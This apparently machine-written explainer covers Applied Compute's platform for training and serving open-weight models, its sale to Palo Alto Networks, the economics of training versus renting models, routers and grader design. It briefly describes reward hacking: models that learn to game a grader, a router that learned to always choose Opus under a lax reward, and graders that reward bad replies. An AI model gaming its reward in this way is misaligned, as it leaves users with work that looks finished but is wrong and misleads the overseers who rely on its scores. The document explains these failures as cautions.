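# Applied Compute's platform for training and serving open-weight AI models, up to its sale agreement with Palo Alto Networks

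## What Applied Compute sold and who built it

Applied Compute is a San Francisco start-up that trains AI models on a company's own data and then runs them for that company. It starts with open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Three former OpenAI researchers founded it in 2025. On 18 November 2026 Palo Alto Networks, a large American cybersecurity company, announced a definitive agreement to buy it (Palo Alto Networks, 2026). Riley (2026) reported in *Palo Alto Networks bets $4.5B on AI startup Applied Compute* that the price was $4.5 billion, all in stock. The deal had not closed by early December. It needs regulatory clearance, and Palo Alto Networks expects to complete it in the fiscal quarter that ends on 30 April 2027.

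By the time of the agreement, the company had a platform for training and serving models and, by its own count, more than $100 million in annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a year). When Applied Compute (2026) opened the platform to outside teams in August, it said its researchers had built models for firms including Microsoft, Nvidia, DoorDash (food delivery), Cognition (AI programming tools), Mercor (training data from human experts) and Harvey (AI for lawyers), most of which sell AI themselves.

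Palo Alto Networks was also a prospective customer at first. According to its chief executive, Nikesh Arora, the company set out to train its own models, evaluated nine providers and then decided to buy Applied Compute, which it had ranked first (Alspach, 2026, *5 Takeaways On Palo Alto Networks' $4.5B Acquisition Deal, AI Growth*). Arora gave that ranking on the day he had to explain the purchase to analysts, so it's weak evidence of how the nine compared.

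### The basic terms, using a refund desk

An online furniture shop that gets a thousand emails a day asking for refunds might want a language model to handle them. The model is a very large file of numbers called weights, "the numbers that set how a model behaves" (Dina, 2026, *Palo Alto Networks buys AI startup Applied Compute for $4.5bn in stock*). For each email, a computer does arithmetic with the weights and produces a reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

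A model is closed if its maker keeps the file on its own machines and rents out access. The shop can then influence the replies mostly through the instructions it sends with each email. If the maker publishes the file, the model is open-weight, and the shop can download the file, change the numbers in it and run the model wherever it likes. The shop can also keep the changed file, so a company like Applied Compute can promise customers that they will own the result.

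Developers train a model's weights in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous quantity of text. The model can then continue almost any passage but doesn't reliably answer questions. Post-training follows, and PyTorch's *A Primer on LLM Post-Training* (2025) credits it with current models' ability to plan, call tools such as a browser, and write code and check that it works. Developers of open-weight models usually do a good deal of post-training before they publish the weights. Applied Compute adds another round, aimed at one company's work.

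One form of that extra round is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the shop collects a few thousand replies by its best clerks and training pushes the weights toward producing similar ones. SFT needs good examples and teaches the model to imitate them. Another form is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts the job itself. It looks up the order, checks the delivery date, reads the refund policy, grants or refuses the refund and writes to the customer. One complete attempt, including tool calls, is called a rollout. A grader then scores the rollout. The grader might be a short program that compares the refund with the policy, a second model that judges the tone of the letter, or a person. Training adjusts the weights to make rollouts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

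The results of reinforcement learning depend on the grader. If the grader checks only for politeness, training can produce a model that writes polite letters but refunds the wrong amount, a failure researchers call reward hacking.

A model only produces text, so it needs software called a harness to look up the order, supply the policy and keep track of the conversation. The model and harness together make an agent. For training, the shop also needs an environment, such as a test copy of its order system, where a mistaken refund costs nothing. Once the model is good enough, the shop takes a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and uses it to handle real emails. Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference, or serving. The stored record of what the agent did with each real email is called a trace. When a clerk overrules a refund, the trace and its correction can be used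 in the next round of training.

This is close to how the company's staff describe their work. In *Ari, Applied Compute's in-house AI research agent*, Sriram (2026) writes that an engagement starts with writing the harness, environment and graders, then moves on to monitoring training runs and reading through what the model did. Sriram says researchers spend much of their day on qualitative checks, such as combing through thousands of records to find out why a model picked up a habit with a tool, or investigating a grader that the model has learned to game.

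### The founders

AI Engineer, a conference organiser, lists Yash Patil as chief executive, Rhythm Garg as chief technology officer and Linden Li as chief architect in its profile *Applied Compute*. All three had worked at OpenAI. The company's launch post, *It's time to get specific* (Yash, Rhythm and Linden, 2025), describes Patil as a key member of the team behind Codex, OpenAI's software-engineering agent. It describes Garg as a core contributor to o1, which it calls the first reasoning model trained with RL (a reasoning model works through a problem in text before it answers), and Li as a core contributor to the systems on which OpenAI ran RL training. The three went on to sell roughly what they had worked on there, namely an agent product, models trained with RL and the systems for training them.

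Those are the founders' own descriptions. SiliconANGLE's *Former OpenAI researchers launch Applied Compute with $80M in funding* (2025) gave the same roles a day later, so it may have taken them from the launch post.

All three were in their early twenties and had studied at Stanford. Patil dropped out and spent two years at OpenAI working on Codex and post-training infrastructure, according to The Generalist's *No one is data ready. Absolutely no one is data ready*, the notes to a podcast interview from 2026, when he was 23. He was at OpenAI in November 2023, when its board dismissed Sam Altman and then took him back. According to the notes, Patil left believing that a company which runs its critical work on someone else's model is building on shifting sand, a belief that is also a sales argument for Applied Compute.

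It is less certain when the founders left OpenAI. *Three OpenAI Kids and the Open Source Gold Rush*, an anonymous profile from the late summer of 2026, says they quit and incorporated in San Francisco in May 2025. But it also says they left five months after the January 2025 release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight reasoning model, which would mean June. Neither the founders nor OpenAI appears to have publicly confirmed the month.

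Other reports make spring 2025 a safe founding date, with May the best guess for the month. On 27 June 2025, Konrad (2025), in *Scoop*, described the three as former OpenAI staff who had raised $20 million, so they are unlikely to have left in late June. SiliconANGLE put the launch "a few months" before that first round, which points to early spring. Alspach reported that Dipak Golechha, the finance chief of Palo Alto Networks, told analysts that Applied Compute had reached $100 million in annualised revenue within 18 months of its founding. Applied Compute announced that figure at the start of November 2026, and counting back 18 months gives May 2025.

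### The research team

The company stayed small for its price. *Three OpenAI Kids and the Open Source Gold Rush* gives a staff of about 25 while the last funding round was still being negotiated, which means August or early September 2026. Other accounts from 2026 report a few dozen people and a headcount that had tripled since January. The figures may differ because the team was growing fast and they come from different months, but they are too imprecise to establish how many employees come with the sale to Palo Alto Networks.

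Yash and colleagues wrote that in October 2025 two-thirds of the staff were former founders, and that the team included winners of mathematics olympiads. In a job advertisement circulating by January 2026, Applied Compute said its staff had built major systems at OpenAI, Scale AI (a data company), Together (a cloud provider for open models), Two Sigma (a hedge fund) and Watershed (climate software). It described the team as a mix of engineers, researchers and operators who work in person in San Francisco's Design District, but gave no numbers for each group.

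The venture firm Kleiner Perkins led a funding round for Applied Compute in April 2026. The next month, one of the firm's investors described keeping a mental shortlist of people good enough to start their own companies, and said Applied Compute had hired several of them (Kleiner Perkins, *Applied Compute*, 2026). An investor's praise for its own investment is weak evidence, but the claim about hiring is at least specific.

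The research posts are better evidence of who did the work. Between March and May 2026 Applied Compute published four of them under their authors' names:

- Agastya Goel and Li, on speeding up RL by choosing "high-leverage" samples
- Oam Patel and Li, on benchmarking inference engines with the kind of traffic that agents generate
- Sam Denton, Ben Scharfstein and Vinjai Vale, on a "Context Engine" for enterprise agents
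- Denton, Dylan Yu and Raymond Feng, on using that engine with the company's own code

Aniruddh Sriram's post on the research agent Ari followed in August. It brought the total to nine named authors in under five months, from a company of perhaps 25 people. One of them, Li, was a founder still writing up technical work a year after the company started. All five posts appeared on the company's own site, so their publication doesn't show whether anyone outside had checked them.

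Researchers also spent time inside customers' teams. Yash and colleagues wrote at the launch that their engineers "embed within companies". In April 2026 the company published a post by Bryan Lee arguing for "forward deployment", the industry's term for stationing technical staff with the customer. Applied Compute changed its pitch several times but kept the practice. Its product page, *Build your model factory*, still offers an "embedded" arrangement in which its researchers join the customer's team, write evaluations based on the customer's product metrics and hand back a trained model.

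Jeff Barg, head of AI at the sales-software firm Clay, credits Applied Compute's team with building the evaluations, training the model router (software that picks a model for each request) and serving it in production. His testimonial is on Applied Compute's home page, *The Best AI is Built, Not Bought*.

AI Engineer describes a business that combines consulting services with charges for compute, so in August 2026 Applied Compute was both a software company and a consultancy. When Patil posted a revenue figure on X in November 2025, many people replied to ask how much of it came from consulting, according to *Three OpenAI Kids and the Open Source Gold Rush*. The mix matters because consulting revenue tends to grow only as fast as a firm can hire, whereas a platform can take on customers without a researcher for each. The company's home page and its August announcement together name eleven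 customers, and with about 25 employees in total, it could not have embedded many people in each.

### From agent workforces to a training cloud

When it launched publicly on 29 October 2025, Applied Compute sold finished agents under the slogan "Specific Intelligence". Yash and colleagues argued that general models produce generalist agents, which are useful but give no company an edge over a competitor that rents the same model. Applied Compute would draw out a customer's internal knowledge, train custom models on it and deploy an "in-house agent workforce" that reported to the customer's staff. They said they were already building models and agents with Cognition, DoorDash and Mercor "in days instead of months".

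An obvious weakness in the argument is that general models keep improving and may overtake a custom one. The founders replied in the launch post that companies with their own agents "don't need to wait for the next public model release". This addresses the worry about delay, but not whether the next public model will make the custom one unnecessary, which customers have to judge case by case.

By February 2026 Applied Compute's offer had grown into a full stack. In an interview that month, Patil described connections to a company's systems of record, an RL training pipeline, tools and permissions for agents, applications for working with them, and monitoring across all of it. He was aiming at financial services, insurance, healthcare and biotech, where firms have decades of accumulated knowledge. This account comes from a summary by TBPN Digest, *Applied Compute's Yash Patil is building continual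 learning AI agents* (2026), which may have other errors, since it credits a benchmark made by Mercor to the French AI lab Mistral. If it has the target industries right, they differ from those of the customers the company later named, which include no bank, insurer or hospital. The nearest to biotech is Latch Bio, which Applied Compute helped with benchmarks for biology agents. The company may also have had unnamed customers in the target industries, because banks and insurers often avoid publicity.

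In April 2026, Applied Compute was still pitching agents. *The Advantage You Own* (Yash, Rhythm and Linden, 2026) compared the leading general models to "brilliant strangers" who don't know how a business works. Applied Compute would train agents on a company's workflows and standards and deploy them beside the company's human experts, whose decisions would feed back into training. Everything would run inside the customer's secure environment. The Context Engine posts from May belong to this phase, since they concern what an agent can remember and look up about a company.

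On 25 August 2026, the company released the Applied Compute Agent Cloud, or AC2, in private beta (open only to teams it admits). It described AC2 as the internal platform its researchers had been using to build customers' models, which customers could now use themselves. The company also changed its argument. It said in the announcement that more capable open models appear every month, so no single model remains an advantage for long, and a company should build a "model factory", a repeatable process that turns its data into better models. This answers the problem of general models overtaking custom ones better than the launch post did. If the graders, data and harness carry over from one base model to the next, a stronger open model is an upgrade. But this doesn't help against a closed model that improves faster than the open ones.

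The main parts of AC2, as the company described them between August and November 2026, were:

- a training stack for RL, SFT, preference optimisation (training on which of two answers people prefer) and self-distillation (training a model on its own answers with the help of hints)
- a console for examining rollouts, comparing runs and revising graders
- a software kit, sandboxes in which code can run safely, and a shared project memory called Contextbase
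- Ari, an AI research agent that monitors runs and reports on them
- dedicated inference for trained checkpoints
- tools for turning production traces into training data
- a model router

Ari shows how the company meant to get more work out of a small staff. Sriram writes that it began as a shared set of skills for Claude and Codex, the assistants of Anthropic and OpenAI. Applied Compute therefore built its own research helper on closed models, although it sells independence from them. In the post's main example, Ari alerted a researcher to a failing run and traced the fault to too many simultaneous rollouts. It then recorded the cause for future runs and relaunched the job at a lower setting. The company chose to show this single run, and the post gives no figure for how often Ari's diagnoses are right. Sriram describes designing experiments and recommending what to try next as plans for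 "tomorrow".

AC2 let Applied Compute sell the same system with more or less of its own labour. *Build your model factory* describes a "managed" arrangement in which the customer's team designs the environments and graders and directs the runs, while Applied Compute maintains the infrastructure. In the embedded arrangement, Applied Compute's researchers do much of the customer team's work. The customer keeps the weights in both cases. The managed version suits firms that already employ machine-learning engineers, as most of the named customers do.

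By 23 November 2026, five days after the sale agreement, neither "Specific Intelligence" nor the agent workforce appeared on the company's home page. Applied Compute now offered to "train, inference, and continuously improve any model". It had launched with a case against relying on general models, but the page now prominently featured its router, which helps customers decide when to use one. Riley calls the router Shift-1. The sample router on the page chooses between OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra, a customised version of the open-weight GLM-5.3 and a model from Nvidia's Nemotron family.

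Palo Alto Networks plans for Applied Compute to keep serving its existing customers, Dina reports, and will sell the platform to its own customers, either in the public cloud or in environments the customer controls. Patil is to become co-chief AI officer of the combined company once the deal closes. The researchers will also work on Palo Alto Networks' security products. Arora told analysts that a company training an agent will also have to train a second model to supervise it, and that Palo Alto Networks therefore had to "get in the training business".

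## Deciding whether to train an open model or rent a closed one

The furniture shop with a thousand refund emails a day has three options. It can write instructions for a closed model and pay for each token. It can give the same instructions to an unmodified open-weight model, run on the shop's own machines or through a hosting company. Or it can train an open model on its own cases. It makes sense to try them in that order, because each costs more to set up than the one before. Trying the first two also shows the shop where a model fails, which it would have to know before training.

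Applied Compute doesn't really dispute this. Solimano (2026), who makes the company's case for training in *Moats Need Models*, says a team can change the harness, the context (whatever the model has in front of it when it answers) and the weights. Most teams work on the harness and the context because they are easier to get at. Solimano concedes that most AI systems will keep relying on those two, and recommends training only for the few workflows that define a company's product, margins and competitive position.

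### What each option is good for

Prompting can improve a model's results substantially. *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 2026) describes adapting instructions to each model's failures on a banking benchmark. One configuration also sent difficult situations to a larger model. The 7% excludes developers' time, and the method requires a way to tell successful runs from failed ones. A shop that can automatically tell a good refund from a bad one has already done much of the work that training requires, so it may as well use that check to improve its prompts first.

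Microsoft's *Your work might not need the smartest model* (2026), written by a developer advocate, similarly advises teams to pick candidates from a leaderboard, test them on their own tasks and look for the "minimal viable model" instead of defaulting to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Microsoft is one of Applied Compute's named customers.

Closed models lead on general quality. Even the makers of Kimi K3, a very large Chinese open model released in July 2026, say it trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6 Astra. An open model used without further training is therefore unlikely to be the best, so it has to be good enough for the job. Training can put an open model ahead on a narrow task. Solimano cites DoorDash's menus and Mercor, where a modest set of expert-labelled tasks was enough to bring a small model to state-of-the-art quality on one task.

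Applied Compute's most persuasive example is Cognition, which wanted a model fast enough to detect bugs while a programmer types. According to Solimano, only one off-the-shelf model was accurate enough, and it was too slow and expensive to run at every keystroke. A specialised model did the job about ten times faster. That figure comes from Applied Compute, but the reasoning is sound, since better instructions do little to reduce the time a large model needs for each token.

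Wanting to control data doesn't necessarily justify training a model, because a company can run an unaltered open model on its own machines. Solimano reports that companies don't want to hand their production traces to the big AI labs, some of which now compete with them, and that some recent models come without an option for zero data retention. But a company that trains through Applied Compute may be giving the same data to a different outsider. Applied Compute promises on its home page that data "never leaves your perimeter". It offers a choice between serverless deployment and a virtual private cloud (a walled-off part of a public cloud), and the promise is easier to believe for the private cloud.

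Downloaded weights also give a company security of supply, whether or not it has trained them, whereas the maker of a closed model can restrict it, raise its price or withdraw it. Dotan (2026), in *Soaring Costs Prompt Fresh Interest in Open Source AI*, reported in June that high AI bills and a dispute over export controls involving Anthropic's Mythos models had made the need for cheaper, more controllable models seem more urgent.

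Control of data and security of supply are reasons to use open weights, but training them is worth the cost only if it improves quality, speed or token prices enough.

### Choosing the base model

A company that decides to train must pick a model to start from. Applied Compute tells customers to choose for each workload by capability, speed and cost, and says AC2 supports all the latest open models. The licence, the country of origin or the hardware can rule out a model before anyone tests it.

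Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which in this case uses only 16 of its 896 sub-networks for any one token. *Kimi K3* (2026), the technical report, gives 104 billion as the number of parameters active at each step. The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs, and the active number largely determines how much arithmetic each token takes. At about four bits per weight, the format Moonshot trained it for, the weights alone fill roughly 1.4 terabytes. Moonshot recommends in its announcement (Kimi, 2026) running the model on 64 or more AI chips.

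The announcement also lists two problems a buyer would have to handle. K3 can make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when a request is ambiguous, which is a problem if the model issues refunds. Its output can also become highly unstable if the harness doesn't pass back all of its earlier reasoning, or if a session started by another model switches to K3 partway through.

Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026, is much smaller than K3. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, so the model does about 40% as much arithmetic per token as K3. Meta ran it on two Mac Studio desktop computers, a setup that is useful for trying the model but impractical for serving thousands of customers. The drawback is the licence, whose "limited commercial terms" let many developers,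 but presumably not all, use the model free. Such licences usually cover altered versions too, so a customer that "owns" weights trained from Muse Spark Open should check what it may do with them.

In Applied Compute's own tests on a set of software bugs, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra fixed 71% at about $0.39 a task, while two leading closed models fixed 78% and 83% at roughly three times the cost (Becker and Garg, 2026, *Training an Agentic Router for Optimal Cost-Performance on SWE Tasks*). Nvidia is a customer of Applied Compute and gave it early access to the model, so Applied Compute had some reason to show Nemotron in a good light.

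Some buyers care most about which country a model comes from. Dotan describes Kimi and Qwen, both Chinese model families, as the default foundation for start-ups around the world. A bank or defence supplier that won't use a Chinese model has fewer options, among which Nemotron and Muse Spark Open are obvious candidates.

The shop should then test the remaining models on its own refund cases before training any of them. It needs a model that already gets some of the hard cases right, because reinforcement learning gives a model little to learn from if none of its attempts succeed. A model that occasionally succeeds at a third of the price may be a better starting point than the one with the highest score.

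### Whether training pays for itself

Suppose a company spends $500,000 on training. It has been renting a model at $3 per million tokens and can serve its own for $1. (All these figures are illustrative.) It saves $2 on every million tokens, so it needs 250 billion tokens to recover the money:

$500,000 ÷ ($3 − $1) per million = 250,000 million tokens

At one billion tokens a day, that takes 250 days.

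If the furniture shop used 20,000 tokens on each of its thousand daily emails, it would use 20 million a day, far short of a billion, and break even after 34 years. On cost alone, training suits companies such as Cognition or Clay, which sell AI products and pay for tokens every time someone uses them. Solimano likewise says these companies feel the problem most, because a real share of their profit margin depends on the model.

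The calculation also assumes that the rented price stays put, and it won't. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the rented price falls at that rate, then after *t* days it is

$3 × 13^(−*t*/365)

and it reaches $1 after about 156 days. By then the company has saved only about $128,000, roughly a quarter of what it spent. From that day on, its own model costs more per token than the rented one. To recover the full $500,000 in time, it would need to use nearly four billion tokens a day.

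The company's own serving cost may also fall as chips and software improve. But even if it falls as fast as the rented price, the gap between them shrinks in proportion, and the total savings never exceed about $285,000.

This may be too harsh. Epoch AI's rate is based on the lowest price for reaching a fixed score, and a renter gets that saving only by moving to newer models as they come out, which can mean rewriting prompts each time. The rate could also slow. And a benchmark score may be a poor guide to how well a model makes refund decisions, so the cheaper rented model might be worse at the job.

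Other considerations make the case for training look weaker. The $500,000 covers only one training run. The $3 rental price may also be too high, because rental prices depend heavily on the kind of traffic. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens for Kimi K3 and $15 for output, but only $0.30 for input its servers have recently processed and stored. Agents reread their own history at every step, and Moonshot says more than 90% of input in coding work gets the lower price. At 90%, input averages $0.57 per million tokens, below the $1 the example allows for self-serving. Output would add to that. A buyer's own bills are a better guide to the total than list prices.

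A company that trains a model only to save money is betting that it has enormous volume or that prices for rented models will fall more slowly than they have been. Training is a better bet if the trained model does something no rented model does, as in Cognition's case.

### The "model factory"

The same trend also threatens a custom model's lead in quality, since one that beats the general models in March may be behind by September. Applied Compute's answer in August was the model factory, in which the customer runs each better base model through the same data, graders and harness.

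How good this answer is depends on how much carries over to the new model. The weights don't, so the customer has to pay for a new training run. Graders carry over in part, but a stronger model may find ways to game them that the weaker one missed. The company says a customer can change base models without changing its harness, yet K3's trouble with missing reasoning history suggests that some models will need adjustments. The data probably lasts best, especially the experts' judgements about what a good answer looks like, because those don't depend on which model produced the answer.

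The decision depends on the cost of a second run, which neither Solimano nor the August announcement gives. In the example above, the company saved $128,000 in the first 156 days, so a run that lasts that long has to cost less than that to be worthwhile on cost alone. If the next base model cuts the company's serving cost to a third, and the rented price falls by the same proportion, the company would save only about $43,000 over the following 156 days at the same volume. A factory whose runs cost hundreds of thousands of dollars would need fast-growing traffic or a real advantage in quality to justify them.

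Customers' experience would be better evidence than arithmetic, but there isn't much yet. The security firm Semgrep says on Applied Compute's home page that its model "keeps improving" as its data and tools evolve, but none of the customers quoted there describes moving a trained workflow from one base model to the next. Few of them could have done so, because AC2 had been open to outside teams for only about three months when Palo Alto Networks agreed to buy the company.

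### What a router saves

Instead of choosing one model for everything, a company can also use a router to send requests to different models. Applied Compute claims that a router trained on AC2 cut the cost of using GPT-6 Astra by 55%.

The claim is plausible, but it means little without the test set and the measure of quality. The company's home page and product page don't mention the 55%, and they don't give either of these for any router. The home page quotes Clay as saying that its router cut inference costs "by up to 47%" while maintaining quality. That figure at least comes from a customer with real traffic, but it is a best case, and Clay doesn't say how it measured quality.

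Other vendors' results show how much a savings figure can leave out. LiteLLM, which makes software for managing access to models, compared its router with sending everything to Claude Opus 5. The router saved 40% and kept 97% of the quality on 220 prompts from six public benchmarks, but saved 74.5% and kept 87% on a different set of 8,399 queries. A vendor could advertise either saving. Cloudflare's router costs a third as much as Claude Opus 5.5 but has a success rate ten points lower on the company's own benchmark, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported smaller savings from routing, up to 30% in some cases.

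Applied Compute has explained one of its routers in detail, an earlier one that doesn't involve Astra. Becker and Garg used SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real bugs from open-source Python projects, in which automatic tests check whether a fix works. They had Nemotron 3 Ultra, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each attempt 497 tasks three times. They then labelled each task with the model that passed most often, or with the cheapest of the tied models if there was a tie. Nemotron got the label on about three-quarters of the tasks.

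Next they used reinforcement learning to train a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to predict the label. This router could look through the code with read-only commands before choosing, and earned one point for choosing the labelled model and nothing for choosing either of the other two. An earlier scoring scheme gave half a point for choosing any model that tied for the best pass rate, and the router trained with it learned to pick Opus every time because Opus was so often among the best.

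In the results below, the dollar figures for the closed models and the router are approximate because they are calculated from the ratios in the post.

| Policy | Bugs fixed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Always Nemotron 3 Ultra | 71.0% | $0.39 |
| Always GPT-5.5 | 77.6% | about $1.17 |
| Always Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.4% | about $1.17 |
| Trained router | about 76% | about $0.88 |
| Perfect choice every time | 89.0% | not stated |

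Becker and Garg sum this up as GPT-5.5's quality for about 25% less. That's true, but the comparison favors the router, because Opus costs about the same as GPT-5.5 and fixes more bugs. A tougher test is to compare the router with assigning tasks at random, 40% to Opus and 60% to Nemotron. On the table's figures, the random mix would also fix about 76% of the bugs, for about $0.70 a task, which is less than the router costs. This check is rough because the costs are rounded and the router's score comes from held-out tasks, while the others cover the whole set. Still, it suggests that this router added little or nothing over random assignment. The post says the router beat the three large models when they did the routing themselves, but it doesn't mention a random mix.

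A later router may well be much better. But most of a saving like 55% can come from the choice of baseline, particularly if the baseline sends every request to Astra, which few careful buyers would do. A customer should ask how the router performs on the customer's own traffic, compared with the best single cheap model and with a random mix of models that costs the same.

### Who does the work

A customer that decides to train must also choose between the managed and embedded arrangements. According to its product page, Applied Compute divides the work as follows.

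| | Managed | Embedded |
|---|---|---|
| Meant for | Product and machine-learning teams | Any team, including those with no one who trains models |
| Environments and graders | The customer's team | Applied Compute's researchers, with the customer's engineers |
| Training runs | The customer's team, on AC2 | Applied Compute's researchers |
| Infrastructure | Applied Compute | Applied Compute, in its own cloud or the customer's |
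| Result | Checkpoints that the team can deploy itself | A finished model |
| Weights | The customer's | The customer's |

The page gives no price for either arrangement. The managed arrangement leaves the customer with people who know how to repeat the training, which the customer needs if the factory argument is right. Under the embedded arrangement, the customer can lose that knowledge when the researchers leave.

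Applied Compute also promises embedded customers a model that "beats the frontier on your own benchmark". But its researchers help write that benchmark, so the company helps set the test that its own product must pass. The customer can easily protect itself by keeping back a few hundred cases that the researchers never see.

Ownership of the weights needs a closer look in both arrangements, because the page promises it but doesn't explain how a customer can move the weights elsewhere. A customer that can't download its weights and run them with another host still depends on Applied Compute, and may soon depend on Palo Alto Networks.

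Prime Intellect is one alternative to Applied Compute and sells much the same bundle: computing power, reinforcement learning, environments, sandboxes, evaluations and deployment. It also trains its own models on the system it sells, and reports annualised revenue of over $100 million, about the same as Applied Compute. Its customers include Ramp, Zapier and Nvidia, and Applied Compute also names Nvidia as a customer. Its individual investors include Brendan Foody of Mercor, Winston Weinberg of Harvey and Jeff Wang of Cognition. All three companies are prominent customers of Applied Compute, so people at some of its best-known customers don't seem to regard it as the only serious option.

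Thinking Machines, a lab founded by former OpenAI staff, offers customers less help and more control than Applied Compute. Its Tinker service, launched in October 2025, suits teams that already know what they want to try, because researchers write their own training procedure and Thinking Machines runs it on its own machines. At launch, Tinker trained a small set of added weights and left the original model unchanged, which is cheaper than the full training that Applied Compute offers.

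A team with strong engineers can also do without a training service. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced support for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on Meta's model in TorchTitan, a free training library. Solimano warns that building a full training system takes months before the first useful result. Ready-made libraries should shorten that time, but they don't supply graders, which Solimano calls the barrier that almost everyone underestimates.

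## Turning a company's quality standards into a reward

Two experienced clerks at the furniture shop may agree on nine refunds out of ten but disagree about a sofa whose owner reported a scratch three weeks after delivery. The refund policy probably doesn't settle the question, and each clerk relies on an unwritten habit. The grader has to settle it, because the model will learn whatever the grader rewards.

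### From expert judgement to a grader

The best cases to start with are the ones the clerks argue about. The shop collects these, adds some ordinary ones, and has the clerks work through them until they agree on each verdict and can explain it. It then writes their reasons as yes-or-no criteria, such as "the refund equals the price paid minus the agreed deduction for damage" or "the letter tells the customer when the money will arrive". A short program can check the refund amount, but checking the letter requires a language model.

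Next, the shop compares the grader's verdicts with the clerks' on cases that nobody used to write the criteria. A single agreement rate can mislead. If the clerks approve 180 of 200 replies and reject 20, a grader that approves everything agrees with them 90% of the time and catches none of the bad replies. The shop should measure separately how many bad replies the grader catches and how many good ones it rejects. It should also measure how often the clerks agree with each other, which is a realistic ceiling for the grader's agreement with them. Finally, it should check whether the grader gives the same reply the same score twice.

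The shop then needs to read each disagreement. Sometimes the grader is wrong, a criterion is vague, or the clerk made a mistake because they were tired. The shop revises the criteria and measures agreement again. Dropbox's *Using LLMs to amplify human labeling and improve Dash search relevance* recommends a similar process for judging search results.

Before training starts, the shop freezes a set of test cases that nobody may use to adjust the grader or the model, or to choose a checkpoint. Microsoft requires customers of its reinforcement fine-tuning service to supply a grader and separate training and validation data. The frozen test cases should be a third set, because a team looks at validation data repeatedly during training.

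Even a grader that is right 98% of the time can make a model worse. If its errors include giving high scores to bad replies, the model can learn to produce more of them, because training reinforces whatever scores well. Wrongly rejecting good replies mostly slows learning, so approving bad ones is usually the worse mistake.

### DoorDash's menus

*Automating Merchant Onboarding at DoorDash* (2026), a case study published on 17 February, is Applied Compute's most complete account of building a grader. When a restaurant joins DoorDash, an AI system turns its photos, PDFs or text into a structured menu, and the restaurant can start taking orders within a day. Menu errors can lead the kitchen to prepare the wrong food. The system handled most menus well but struggled with a long tail of messy ones. Ying Yang, who runs machine learning for merchants at DoorDash, said attempts to improve it were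 bringing only marginal gains.

DoorDash's experts disagreed about how to structure a menu, so the team couldn't simply write down the rules for a good one. But the experts agreed much more easily when they compared a finished menu with a correct version. The team therefore built a grader to make that comparison.

At DoorDash's office in Sunnyvale, California, Applied Compute's staff used the verdicts of DoorDash's quality reviewers to build an automated grader. They revised it until its scores were more consistent and closer to the reviewers' judgements. George Ignatius, a DoorDash engineer, said it followed the reviewers' own rules, including "the judgment-heavy edge cases". Neither company has published how often the grader agreed with the reviewers.

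The grader then supplied the reward for training a second model, which corrects the existing system's menus. It sorted the errors in each corrected menu by type, following DoorDash's style guidelines, and combined them into a single score. Weighting the errors is a business decision, because if a misspelled dish loses as many points as a missing one, training rewards the model equally for fixing either. Applied Compute doesn't give the weights or name the base model, though it says the team tried several. It quotes some of the trained model's reasoning, in which the model puts a "Taco Dinner" with rice, beans and salad in a different category from tacos served alone.

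After the automated scores levelled off at a good result, human graders checked the model's output under stricter conditions. DoorDash then ran an A/B test comparing the new version with the existing system on what Applied Compute calls a large sample of production menus. Human reviewers graded both versions. The share of low-quality menus was roughly 30% lower with the new version, and DoorDash deployed the correction model on all its US menu traffic.

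The test measured low-quality menus, so that is the result to quote, although the case study's subtitle describes it as a 30% reduction in "critical menu errors". Errors can fall by more than low-quality menus do, because a menu may still be low-quality after a model fixes two of its three serious errors.

Applied Compute doesn't say what share of menus were low-quality before the change. If it was 10%, a 30% reduction brought it down to 7%, or 30 fewer low-quality menus per thousand. If it was 1%, the same reduction brought it down to 0.7%, or three fewer per thousand. The two cases may justify very different spending.

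The number of menus needed to test the claim also depends on the base rate. By the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), and with separate samples for the two versions, reviewers would have to grade about 1,350 menus per version to detect a fall from 10% to 7%, and nearly 15,000 per version to detect a fall from 1% to 0.7%. ZenML, in *Automating Merchant Onboarding with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also points out that the sample size and confidence intervals are missing.

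It's also unclear how much of the gain came from training. The old system produced a menu in a single step, while the new one added a model to correct it. An untrained model might have caught some of the same mistakes, but Applied Compute doesn't report testing one. Still, this is better evidence than most customer stories offer, because people judged the output on real menus and DoorDash then used the model across the country.

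### Results for other customers

Applied Compute and its partners have also published training results with Cognition, Harvey and Mercor. The table gives the main ones.

| Customer | Task | Base model | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition | Finding bugs in newly changed code | An unnamed open model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gap in F1 score closed from 0.09 to 0 on bugs like those in training, and from 0.49 to 0.29 on Cognition's own bugs |
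| Harvey | Legal work from source documents | GLM-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | Criteria met rose from 85.3% to 91.3%, ahead of both; tasks with every criterion met rose from 5.9% to 12.6%, behind Opus |
| Mercor (January 2026) | Banking, consulting and legal work | GLM-4.6 | The same model before training | Tasks passed at the first attempt nearly doubled from 3.8% |
| Mercor (February 2026) | The same benchmark | GLM-4.7 | Leading closed and open models | 26.6% of corporate law tasks passed at the first attempt, the best score at the time; fourth overall by mean score |

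The Cognition project shows most clearly how a product decision becomes a formula. Feng, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing SWE-Check*, two from each company, describe a model that looks for bugs while a programmer works. They gave it changes to public code in which programmers had later found and fixed bugs, and compared its reports with the known bugs. Precision (P) is the share of reported bugs that are real, and recall (R) is the share of real bugs that the model reports. An F-score combines them:

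F = (1 + β²) × P × R ÷ (β² × P + R)

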